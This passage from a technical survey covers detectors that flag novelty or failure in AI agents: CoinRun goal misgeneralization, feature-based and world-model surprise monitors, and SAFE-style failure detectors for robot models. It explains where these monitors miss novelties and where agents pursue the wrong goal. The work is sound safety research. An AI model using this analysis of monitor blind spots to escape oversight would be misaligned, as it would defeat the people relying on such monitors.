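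One detail of the calibration is more damaging than the timing. A threshold at the *p*th percentile on ordinary levels led the agent to ask on very nearly *p*% of steps on the moved-coin levels. So moving the coin hardly changed how often it asked. If the rates match at every threshold, the AUROC for telling moved-coin steps from ordinary ones is 0.5. (The expert's actions also changed which screens the agent reached, so this is not a clean test.)

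### Deep SVDD on images and features

The researchers then turned to Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description. It trains a separate network φ to map familiar inputs close to a fixed centre c, and scores a new input x by its squared distance from that centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Deep SVDD is trained to minimize the average score on familiar data, so familiar inputs end up in a tight ball and anything well outside it counts as anomalous. It learns new features to do this, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses the policy's existing features.

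One version took the raw screen image as input, and the other took the weak agent's penultimate layer, the last one before the action outputs. Trinh and colleagues expected high scores as soon as a coin appeared in the middle of a level, since this never happened in training. The raw-image version barely beat the action scores. The penultimate-layer version was clearly better, and with it the agent asked for help throughout the level instead of mainly at the wall. But they found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

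They attribute the weak raw-image result to the coin taking up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Deep SVDD's training may have made this worse, because it favours a φ that ignores differences among familiar screens, and nothing in the training data indicates that φ should preserve the coin's position. A detector can therefore lose information about the coin even when the input image contains it.

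### Asking at random

A baseline that requests help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what is on the screen, significantly outperformed the action scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The penultimate-layer version of Deep SVDD came closest to the baseline.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking for help at random does well because it brings in the expert early, before the agent goes wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose that expert help on any one of ten steps near the coin is enough to collect it. An agent that gets help on a random 10% of steps has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 65%, of getting it at least once in that window. A detector that triggers the same amount of help, but only at the wall, has no chance of doing so, and the difference comes entirely from timing. The 65% figure is too high for many real levels, which need several good actions in a row.

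It follows that beating an agent without help is weak evidence for a detector. Every method in the experiment did that, including the one with no information. (The RESCUE study uses random alarms as a reference for robot monitors too.)

### Two policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a detector could do, the researchers trained two reference policies directly on the moved-coin levels. At each step, each policy chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One policy took the screen image as input, and the other took the activations of the weak agent's penultimate layer. These policies are impractical because training them requires the expert and the novel levels, but they give an idea of how useful each input could be.

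Both did far better than random asking and every detector, and better than the expert playing alone. They got there in different ways:

| Input to the reference policy | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The image-reading policy consistently requested expert help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The feature-reading policy tended to request it near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. The coin was often on a ledge in these levels, so help there was useful even to a policy with no information about the coin. But the feature-reading policy learned this pattern from the test levels, and a detector fitted to ordinary levels cannot learn it.

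Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not capture whether a coin is present. The evidence is good but indirect, because a policy trained for reward may leave information in its features unused if another strategy works. A more direct test would freeze the features and train a classifier on them to detect whether a coin is on the screen.

Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of a level and compared the network's estimate of future reward with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. But their agents missed the moved coin less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have. The coin seems to have had some small influence on the agents' behavior, so "barely registered" may be more accurate than "absent".

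### Why a detector cannot recover what the network discards

Let h(x) be the activations that a network computes from a screen x, and let g be any detector that reads only those activations. If two screens x₁ and x₂ give h(x₁) = h(x₂), then g(h(x₁)) = g(h(x₂)), so the detector cannot distinguish the two screens, even with a better score or more calibration data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls this problem feature collapse, where a model may give a novel input the same representation as a known one.

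Exact equality is rare, but the argument also holds by degrees. Let V be the total variation distance between the activations in familiar and novel situations, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of activations. The activations that set off a detector's alarm are one such set, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ V

If V is 0.1, a detector with 5% false alarms per step can catch at most 15% of the novel steps. For the raw screens V is 1, because the pixels show whether there is a coin in the middle of the level. Each layer can lower V or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

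Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the same argument about image classifiers. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Scores from the output layer have the same problem, because the network computes its outputs from these features. To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and novel images, much as Trinh and colleagues trained reference policies on the test levels. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets. The estimate is approximate, because a nonlinear classifier might separate them better.

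Training may discard something so visible because it does not help to predict the labels. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an idealised classifier that keeps as little information as it can while still predicting its labels. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to predict the disease, so the ideal classifier retains no information about whether an image is an X-ray. Real networks compress less than this, so the paper extends the argument to partial loss using Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a variable from a signal that carries little information about it.

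The theorem does not apply directly to CoinRun because it assumes that the discarded feature is independent of the useful ones, whereas the coin was perfectly correlated with the wall. Either cue would have been enough to find the end of the level, so a network that had one gained little from the other. CoinRun also shows that the discarded cue can be the object the designers wanted the agent to reach.

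### Limits of the argument

The argument applies only to the activations that the detector uses, and Trinh and colleagues used those from one layer. The first layer works directly on the pixels, so the coin may well leave a trace there that later layers remove. But earlier layers also retain more of the backgrounds and ground colours that make raw images hard to monitor.

Policies with memory are another exception. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory, so identical screens produced identical activations regardless of what had happened before. A recurrent network could in principle encode that the character has been at the wall for 200 steps, and a detector could read this even if no single screen looked odd. That alarm would still come late. An early alarm would require the hidden state to encode the coin when it first came into view, and training on ordinary levels does little to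 encourage this.

Changing the training is more promising. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues saw a similar effect in a grid game where agents earn reward by collecting apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in place of apples after the monsters were gone, while an agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, did not. Once designers know which cue to vary, though, they no longer need a detector for that cue, only for the kinds of novelty they didn't think to include in training.

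Features learned from other data might cover some of that. Yang and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, at a true-positive rate of 95%, for images from outside the training domain. The rate was 38.9% for a network pretrained on varied images and then fine-tuned on one domain, 32.9% for one trained from scratch with an auxiliary contrastive loss, and 0.9% for a pretrained network left unchanged. But the unchanged network's rate was 79.7% for unfamiliar classes within the domain, so Yang and colleagues use it as a first filter and the task-trained network as a second. For a robot, the first filter would amount to input-space detection, because the unchanged network is not part of the policy.

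A detector may still miss information that the activations contain. Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated a given kind of novelty from familiar data. But the best directions for one kind made detection of other kinds worse, and a designer who has only familiar data cannot tell which directions to keep.

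### The later benchmark

The moved coin in CoinRun tests only one game and one kind of change. Several of the same researchers then built YRC-Bench, named after the decision to "yield and request control". *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports results on 19 environments: three grid-navigation tasks, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The agent trains on one version of a task and encounters the changed version and the expert only at test time. CoinRun is one of the games, but the change is from easy levels to hard ones, which tests capability more than goals.

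This time, each step under the expert's control reduces the agent's reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. The final score combines results for several values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that leaves every step to the expert earns a total reward of about zero.

The designer also has to choose a threshold without seeing the test environments. Danesh and colleagues tune it on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability tuned the same way, again beat more elaborate methods in several of them.

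Danesh and colleagues trained reference policies on the test tasks with different inputs. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received the raw observations outperformed those that received only the agent's hidden features or action outputs. The gap was smaller in the grid tasks, where the observations are already compact symbols. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not learn useful information about uncertainty that is easy to extract.

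A grid task with lethal lava was a partial exception. Deep SVDD came close to the reference policies there when it used both hidden features and action probabilities. This result is hard to interpret because the preprint describes the detector inconsistently. In the main text, a high anomaly score triggers a request for help, but in the appendix, a low score does.

A box-packing task for the robot arm suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. The weakest reference policy used only the agent's action probabilities and scored 0.83. The best detectors that a designer could deploy also used the action outputs, but they scored 0.73. The outputs contained enough information to decide better when to ask, but a single threshold on a confidence score did not extract it.

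## World-model agents: surprise in predicted hidden states

The CoinRun agents learned only from reward, so their training did little to make them represent the coin separately from the wall. A world model is a network trained to predict the next observation or hidden state from the current one and an action, so representing details that do not affect the reward can still improve its predictions. Some agents learn a world model and choose their actions from its hidden state. When something novel happens, the model's prediction should be wrong, and the size of the error can serve as a novelty score.

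### Prediction and correction

The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer series. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. It goes through four stages at every step:

1. A recurrent network updates the hidden state from the previous hidden state, latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
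2. From hₜ alone, without the new image xₜ, a predictor outputs a probability distribution p(zₜ | hₜ) over the latent state zₜ, a compact code for the current situation.
3. An encoder takes hₜ and the image and outputs a corrected distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), from which the agent draws zₜ.
4. The actor, which is the agent's policy, chooses an action from hₜ and zₜ.

Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correction and the prediction:

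KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln[q(z)/p(z)]

Suppose one latent variable encodes whether a door is open, although real latent variables have no such labels. The agent uses the right key, and the model predicts an open door with probability 0.9. If the image shows an open door, the corrected probability might be 0.98, and the surprise is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.9) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.1), or 0.05. If the door stays shut and the corrected probability of an open door is 0.02, the surprise is 0.02 ln(0.02/0.9) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.1), or 2.16. If the model had given both outcomes a probability of 0.5, the surprise would be 0.60 either way, so a poor predictor raises the surprise for the normal event and lowers it for the abnormal one.

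Dreamer's training minimizes this divergence, so it should be low in familiar situations. It may not be close to zero, because DreamerV3's training loss does not penalize values below 1.

### A rule without a tuned threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector on DreamerV2, the previous version. They wanted to avoid a hand-set threshold, since choosing one requires some idea of how large the effect of an unknown novelty will be. Their detector computes two more distributions using an empty hidden state, h₀. One is a blank guess with neither memory nor image, and the other uses the image alone. The detector raises an alarm when

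KL(q ‖ p(z | h)) > KL(q ‖ p(z | h₀)) − KL(q ‖ p(z | h₀, x))

The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on the blank guess. In the door example, suppose the blank guess is 50–50 and the image alone gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever it shows. The right side is 0.60 − 0.05, or about 0.54, whether the door opens or not. The open door's surprise of 0.05 is below this, and the stuck door's surprise of 2.16 is above it.

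The threshold adjusts at every step and requires no examples of novelty. But the designer cannot adjust the rule to accept more delay in exchange for fewer false alarms, and it has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that the divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality can fail without any novelty. Early in training, the detector flagged everything as novel because the model could not yet predict ordinary events.

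### Delay and false alarms

The researchers trained agents from images on a small grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated bodies. They then changed the environment but kept the agent's policy fixed. One comparison method, RIQN, uses an ensemble to predict the features of the next observation and adds up the errors with CUSUM. Another, PP-Mare, decodes Dreamer's predicted and corrected latent states into images and compares them pixel by pixel. The researchers tuned both methods for each environment.

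The table gives the average number of steps between the novelty and the alarm, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Novelty | Surprise rule | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars turn invisible | ≤ 0.01 (≥ 0.99) | 2.33 (≥ 0.99) | 2.87 (0.938) |
| Kangaroo, character switches floors | 9.9 (0.787) | 85.2 (0.281) | 166.3 (0.541) |
| Boxing, one arm stops working | 52.6 (0.708) | 22.5 (0.605) | 347.5 (0.505) |
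| Seaquest, gravity gets stronger | 45.8 (0.949) | 24.1 (0.882) | 157.3 (0.390) |
| Walker, mild image noise | 17.6 (0.573) | 50.9 (0.407) | 2.73 (0.883) |
| Quadruped, much stiffer joints | 112.9 (0.507) | 52.9 (0.415) | 103.0 (0.489) |

The surprise rule detected obvious visual changes almost at once. It took longer when the change appeared only in the results of the agent's actions, as with the disabled arm. No method did better than chance on the stiff-jointed quadruped.

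The surprise rule's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. RIQN's averaged 28% on the simulated bodies and 31% on Atari. RIQN was often the fastest to detect novelties in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, but its false-alarm rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that raises alarms that often will usually raise one soon after a novelty. The paper does not state whether these rates count steps or episodes. If they count steps, a 1% rate could still mean a false alarm in most 100-step episodes.

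Some of the shortest delays may also make detection look faster than it is. Longer limbs and higher friction were present from the first step, and surprise tends to be high in the first few steps of any episode because the model has almost no history to predict from. Introducing the changes mid-episode would be a cleaner test. In later driving simulations, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, 2025) found that surprise grew with sensor noise, and they used surprise to decide which sensors the agent should ignore.

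The surprise rule uses hₜ and zₜ, which the actor takes as input, but not the activity of the actor's own layers. This distinction matters because Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the entropy of the actor's choices was only weakly related to surprise. That entropy can stay the same while the world model's predictions are failing, which is one more reason to doubt policy entropy as a novelty score.

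### Foresight: a world model beside the policy

Robot models such as OpenVLA and π0 do not work this way, so a designer who wants a world-model monitor for them has to train a separate world model on camera images and actions. Surprise then measures the monitor's prediction error, and the policy might still handle an event that the monitor predicts badly or fail at one that it predicts well.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model, V-JEPA 2-AC, and treats the policy as a black box. At each replanning step, the world model takes the last eight camera frames and the action chunk the policy has just proposed, and predicts a latent vector for what should happen next. A small transformer then reads all the predictions so far and outputs a failure score.

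Foresight's transformer learns from rollouts labelled as successes or failures, so it needs examples of failure, unlike the Dreamer detector. It may learn any pattern in the predictions that separates successes from failures. No part of Foresight explicitly compares a prediction with the outcome, so it does not compute surprise.

The main comparison is with SAFE, which is trained on the same kind of labels but takes the policy's hidden states as input. The table shows the recurrent version of SAFE.

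| Simulated tasks | Average steps in a success | Foresight: AUROC | SAFE: AUROC | Foresight: balanced accuracy | SAFE: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, tabletop | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long, stacking and packing | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, household chores | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The AUROCs are close, and Foresight's clearest advantage is in balanced accuracy on the longest tasks. The permitted false-alarm rate on those tasks was 20%. If the actual rate was the same, Foresight caught about 76% of the failures. The permitted rate for the other two benchmarks was 2%, but the calibration sets were too small to guarantee it. ManiSkill-Long had only about ten successful calibration rollouts per fold.

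On physical robots, Foresight's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.93 for four policies, and it was the best detector for three of them. A version that scored each prediction without the earlier ones had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.59, so the useful information is evidently in how the predictions change over a rollout.

The detector treats the policy as a black box, but its performance still depended on which policy it was trained on. A detector trained on rollouts of the robot model π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.94 on rollouts of ACT, a smaller policy, but one trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object and comes back for it later, which a detector trained only on ACT may score as a failure.

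In another transfer test, a detector trained on one policy's LIBERO-Long rollouts had an AUROC of 0.64 on OpenVLA's, but a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With a single fixed threshold, that balanced accuracy would imply an AUROC of at least 0.80. The difference must come from the threshold, which varies over the rollout, while the AUROC uses only each rollout's highest score. The detector may partly measure elapsed time, since its inputs include the step number and OpenVLA's failed simulated attempts run to the step limit. The EgoOddball study examines this problem directly.

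Foresight also needs a lot of computation. It has about 1.3 billion parameters and takes 184 milliseconds per call on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, while SAFE's detector adds less than 1 millisecond to a policy that is already running. Foresight runs only when the policy replans, which may leave enough time for the computation but delays detection. In the physical tests with ACT, the robot carried out 100 steps per plan, so a mistake just after one check could go unscored for almost 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues show examples of alarms before the end of failed rollouts but report no average detection time.

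### A monitor trained only on normal behaviour

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) detect failures without training on examples of them. They trained a small world model, with about 570,000 trainable parameters, on the output of Nvidia's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained network that compresses images. The model takes recent images, joint readings and actions and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the next latent state. Their main score is the average predicted standard deviation, which is available before the next image arrives. They also tested the prediction error, which is closer to Dreamer's surprise.

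In Push-T, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into place, the uncertainty score was generally higher when the researchers recoloured the block or reduced its friction. The harder test used a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. A technician controlled the robot remotely, so there was no policy network whose internal activity could be measured.

With a permitted false-alarm rate of 15%, predicted uncertainty detected 95.1% of the failed cable runs and raised false alarms in 12.1% of the normal ones. Prediction error detected 87.5%, with 11.7% false alarms. The best competing method detected 91.3%, using about twenty times as many trainable parameters. These figures are averages over 32 random choices of calibration runs. The test set held only nine failed runs and seven normal ones, so the lead of 3.8 percentage points over the best competing method amounts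 to about a third of one failed run.

In the failure that Ward and colleagues show in detail, uncertainty rose quickly before the grippers dropped the cable. A monitor needs this kind of early warning, but one example does not establish a typical lead time. Once the cable had fallen out of view, uncertainty returned to normal, so a system that checked only the current score would miss a failure that had already happened. The monitor produced more than nine scores per second on an Nvidia H100, which was fast enough for this robot, though it was the slowest method tested.

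*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with a second world model trained on known failures. If a video fits neither the success model nor the failure model, the system classifies it as an anomaly. On videos from a robot that reads industrial gauges, the system distinguished successes, known failures and anomalies with over 90% accuracy, and did so earlier than a human observer.

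### Surprise at familiar events

In Ward and colleagues' cable runs, uncertainty also rose during normal attempts to grasp a cable, because these attempts were rare in the training data. A world model can be inaccurate simply because an event is rare, and more training data would lower the uncertainty score without making the event safer.

Zollicoffer and colleagues found a similar problem in their grid world. The agent always started on the left of a door and walked right, so it had no reason to look at the door from behind. When they disabled the goal and started the agent on the other side, the detector treated the unfamiliar view of the door as the novelty and classified only 49% of transitions correctly. Accuracy rose to 91% after they trained an agent from both sides. It is debatable whether the original alarms were false. The view had always been possible in that environment, but the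 policy had no practice there either, so caution might have been reasonable.

The choice of world model also affects detection. On the Atari game Freeway, a transformer-based model took 3 to 13 steps to detect changes that DreamerV2 detected immediately, and its AUROC for frozen cars was 0.681, compared with 0.985 for DreamerV2. Zollicoffer and colleagues link this to game states that were too rare in the transformer's training data.

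One remedy is to discount errors where the model is unsure. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) use cameras to monitor a human-operated crane, and divide each prediction error by the model's predicted standard deviation. A 6-centimetre error with a predicted standard deviation of 4 centimetres then counts the same as a 1.5-centimetre error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Ward and colleagues' approach is nearly the opposite, because it raises an alarm when the standard deviation itself is high. Discounting should reduce false alarms in rare but normal situations. It could also suppress a real alarm if the model becomes unsure because the situation is novel.

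### Novelty without surprise

A flexible world model can also make a novel scene look familiar. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports that visually convincing models still hallucinate when conditions differ from training. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), a video model under extreme lighting recoloured the scene to match its training data. If Dreamer's encoder did the same, the corrected latent state would agree with the prediction and surprise would stay low. A separate uncertainty estimate can help, and in the video example it marked the recoloured regions as unreliable.

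Even when the model represents a novelty correctly, surprise may be brief. In CoinRun, a Dreamer agent's surprise would probably spike when the misplaced coin first came into view. After that, the hidden state would include the coin, and the coin's movement across the screen would be easy to predict. Surprise would fall while the agent was still on course to run past the coin, so the detector would have to catch the first spike.

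Averaging can hide a novelty too. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) compared DreamerV3's predictions for the next 15 steps with what a model car then did. When they moved the agent from simulation to the real car, the error rose at once and the reward fell soon after. When they later put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip, the car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error hardly changed. The error for the car's turning speed did show a clear peak. RAPT's alarm on any single unlikely reading addresses the same weakness.

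High surprise also does not mean that the agent will fail. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested agents that use a world model to plan how to push the block in Push-T, with 256 attempts at each of four levels of novelty. Prediction error rose with novelty, but the errors of successful and failed attempts largely overlapped, even at the highest level. A threshold on prediction error would have stopped many attempts that succeeded.

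## SAFE: a failure detector trained on a robot model's hidden states

A detector trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts can learn which internal signals accompany failure, not just novelty. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for large robot models in *SAFE*, and it has become a standard baseline. They wanted one detector for many tasks, because a general-purpose robot will receive instructions for which nobody has collected examples of failure. Such robots need a failure detector because they succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% at unfamiliar ones.

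### From images to actions

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state, and outputs actions. Developers start with a network pretrained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations. At each planning step, the model outputs a chunk of H actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the next planning step.

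The network converts the images and words into vectors, and models differ in how they turn the last layer's vectors into movement. OpenVLA outputs discrete tokens that each stand for a small range of movement, and it plans only one action at a time. π0-FAST also outputs tokens, but they encode a compressed chunk of actions. π0 refines a noisy chunk of actions over repeated passes, and on each pass the network outputs a velocity, the direction in which to shift the chunk.

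SAFE uses the vectors from just before this last conversion. At each planning step, OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce one vector per token, while π0 produces one for each action in each refinement pass. Gu and colleagues reduce these to a single vector eₜ by keeping the first, keeping the last, averaging them, or joining the first to the last. They choose the method that works best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks.

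### Two small detectors

SAFE-MLP applies a two-layer network g to each vector separately, converts the output to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ, and adds up the values:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The score after t steps, sₜ, lies between 0 and t. In training, each step of a failed rollout adds t − sₜ to the loss and each step of a successful one adds sₜ, which pushes the network's outputs towards 1 in failed rollouts and 0 in successful ones. If the network outputs 0.1 for ten steps and 0.8 for the next five, the score is 1 + 4 = 5. The score can never fall, so any increase during a stumble remains after the robot recovers.

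SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, whose score can fall again:

sₜ = σ(LSTM(e₁, …, eₜ))

Its loss at each step is the cross-entropy −[y ln sₜ + (1 − y) ln(1 − sₜ)], where y is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one. Training either detector usually takes less than a minute.

Both need only one label per rollout, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. But every step of a failed rollout then counts as a failure, even the steps where the robot was still doing well.

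The alarm threshold varies over the rollout, following a method called functional conformal prediction. Park and colleagues, who use the same method, spell out the calculation. They split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the mean score μₜ at each step and a width wₜ, the largest deviation from the mean at that step once outlying rollouts are excluded. For each rollout j in the second group, they find the largest scaled excess:

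Dⱼ = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ

The threshold is μₜ + q·wₜ, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and a fraction 1 − α of the Dⱼ are at or below q. If q is 1.5, the threshold is 0.16 at an easy step with a mean of 0.10 and a width of 0.04, and 0.60 during a delicate grasp with a mean of 0.30 and a width of 0.20.

### The failure zone

A detector can transfer between tasks only if failures at different tasks produce similar features inside the network. Gu and colleagues checked this with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions that is designed to keep near neighbours together. They ran π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks in simulation. Features from failed attempts at different tasks gathered in one region, which they call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot. t-SNE was not given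 the success labels, so the grouping was already present in the features.

However, π0-FAST usually failed on LIBERO in the same visible way. Its actions became unstable and the arm swung into odd positions, often out of the camera's view. The zone may represent this one kind of failure rather than failure in general. Other results fit this reading. OpenVLA's failures, in which it mostly froze or shook in place, formed small clusters scattered across the plot. On a physical arm with 13 more varied tasks, π0-FAST's successes and failures did not visibly separate.

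### Familiar and held-out tasks

The tests covered three models on LIBERO-10, a reproduction of π0 on a second simulator, SimplerEnv, and π0-FAST on the physical arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. In each test, the researchers held out some tasks from training. The table gives AUROCs for the training tasks before the slash and for the held-out tasks after it.

| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Nearest neighbours (cosine) | Mahalanobis |
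|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.53 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.54 |

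On held-out simulated tasks, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78 and the best distance method averaged 0.74. The distance methods all used past failures too, scoring each step by its distance from past successes minus its distance from past failures. Because both approaches used failure labels, the comparison measures the benefit of training a network, not the value of the labels. On LIBERO with π0 and π0-FAST, training a network gave no benefit over using distances.

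The physical arm gave the weakest result. SAFE-MLP fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on held-out tasks, and its lead of 0.04 over the best distance method was smaller than the typical variation between task splits. (The figures for training tasks are somewhat flattering to every method, because the researchers tuned the settings on the same rollouts.)

Scores based on token probabilities, the nearest equivalent of policy entropy, averaged between 0.54 and 0.62 on held-out tasks. Agia's check on successive action plans had the best held-out result with π0-FAST on LIBERO (0.85), but was no better than chance with π0. It also requires sampling several plans at each step, and sampling ten instead of one makes π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

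Failed LIBERO rollouts run to the step limit, so rollout length alone would separate them perfectly from successful ones. Gu and colleagues therefore cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC. This does not remove differences between tasks, and the EgoOddball study examines how much task mix and duration explain results on SAFE's released data.

### Detection time and false alarms

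Annotators watched recordings of failed rollouts and marked the moment when they would have taken over. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before that moment. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first step, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 15%.

The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms must come from the starting scene and the instruction. The detector may have recognised a difficult starting position, or it may have learned which tasks usually fail. Either could be a reason not to start an attempt, but that is different from noticing that an attempt is going wrong. In the examples shown with physical robots, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

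The failure times marked by human annotators are also uncertain. When a policy froze, annotators waited a few seconds before marking a failure, in case it recovered. When a plausible attempt ran out of time, they marked the last step as the failure, which makes any alarm look early.

SAFE's false alarm rate on held-out tasks was close to the permitted rate in two of the five settings and above it in the other three, including the one with a physical arm. The calibration rollouts came from the training tasks, so the conformal guarantee did not apply. No baseline kept to the permitted rate in every setting either.

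### What failure labels change

A detector that measures distance from past successes also raises alarms at harmless novelty, as Agia's encoder detector did with the unfamiliar boxes. SAFE gives weight only to features that distinguished failures from successes in its training data.

Suppose one activation, A, rose in every training failure, while another, B, varied only with the scene's appearance. The trained detector will depend on A and ignore B, so a new tablecloth that changes B causes no alarm. If a new kind of failure changes only B, the detector misses it. A detector that instead measured distance from the activations in successful runs would raise an alarm in both cases.

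The excess false alarms suggest that SAFE only partly ignores harmless novelty. Its tests provide less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of failure, because the robot can still fail held-out tasks in familiar ways, such as missing a grasp. Supervision also requires examples of failure. The physical experiment needed 390 failed attempts, which would be hard to justify if each one risked damage.

### Finding the failure within a rollout

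Park and colleagues tackle the problem that SAFE labels normal steps as failures. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns from the same whole-rollout labels but does not apply them to every step. Its main loss compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

max(0, m − max sₜ(failed) + max sₜ(successful))

With a margin m of 1, peaks of 0.7 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. To reduce the loss, the detector must give a high score somewhere in the failed rollout, and it has to learn where.

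A second loss uses the sharpest rise in the score as an estimate of when failure begins, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The researchers add this loss only after 50 rounds of training, because the sharpest rise is a poor estimate before then. Alone, the second loss gave a balanced accuracy of 0.58 with OpenVLA and 0.60 with π0. The main loss alone gave 0.83 and 0.86, and the two together gave 0.84 and 0.89.

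On held-out LIBERO tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.834 with OpenVLA and 0.892 with π0, compared with 0.775 and 0.801 for SAFE-MLP. On a physical arm, it reached 0.914 for moving cubes and 0.972 for kitchen tasks, compared with 0.797 and 0.878. With a newer model, π0.5, on a third simulator, it reached 0.713, barely above the 0.704 from a nearest-neighbour distance.

It is less clear how much of this comes from avoiding false labels. When Park and colleagues gave every step the rollout's label in their own system, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points, to roughly 0.65 with OpenVLA. But SAFE-MLP also gives every step the rollout's label and averaged 0.80, so this labeling alone cannot explain so large a drop.

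Hide-and-Seek's gain in timing is clearer. Using failure onsets marked by the language model GPT-5.2, Park and colleagues found that SAFE-MLP's alarms came after onset on average in three of four settings. With OpenVLA on held-out tasks, the average delay was 27% of the rollout's length. SAFE-MLP's score is a running total that takes time to build up, which helps explain the delay. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came, on average, between 2 and 8% of the rollout's length before onset. These averages cover only the failures that each detector caught, and many of Hide-and-Seek's alarms could still have been late.

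The failure score can also help select actions. When π0 generated several action chunks and the robot executed the one with the lowest score, success on held-out LIBERO rollouts rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### Training on perturbed rollouts

Another way to improve SAFE is to widen its training data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects to familiar scenes and reworded the instructions without changing the task. They ran the unchanged policy under these conditions and added the rollouts to the detector's training and calibration data. They then tested the detector on stronger changes, which on the physical arm included new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

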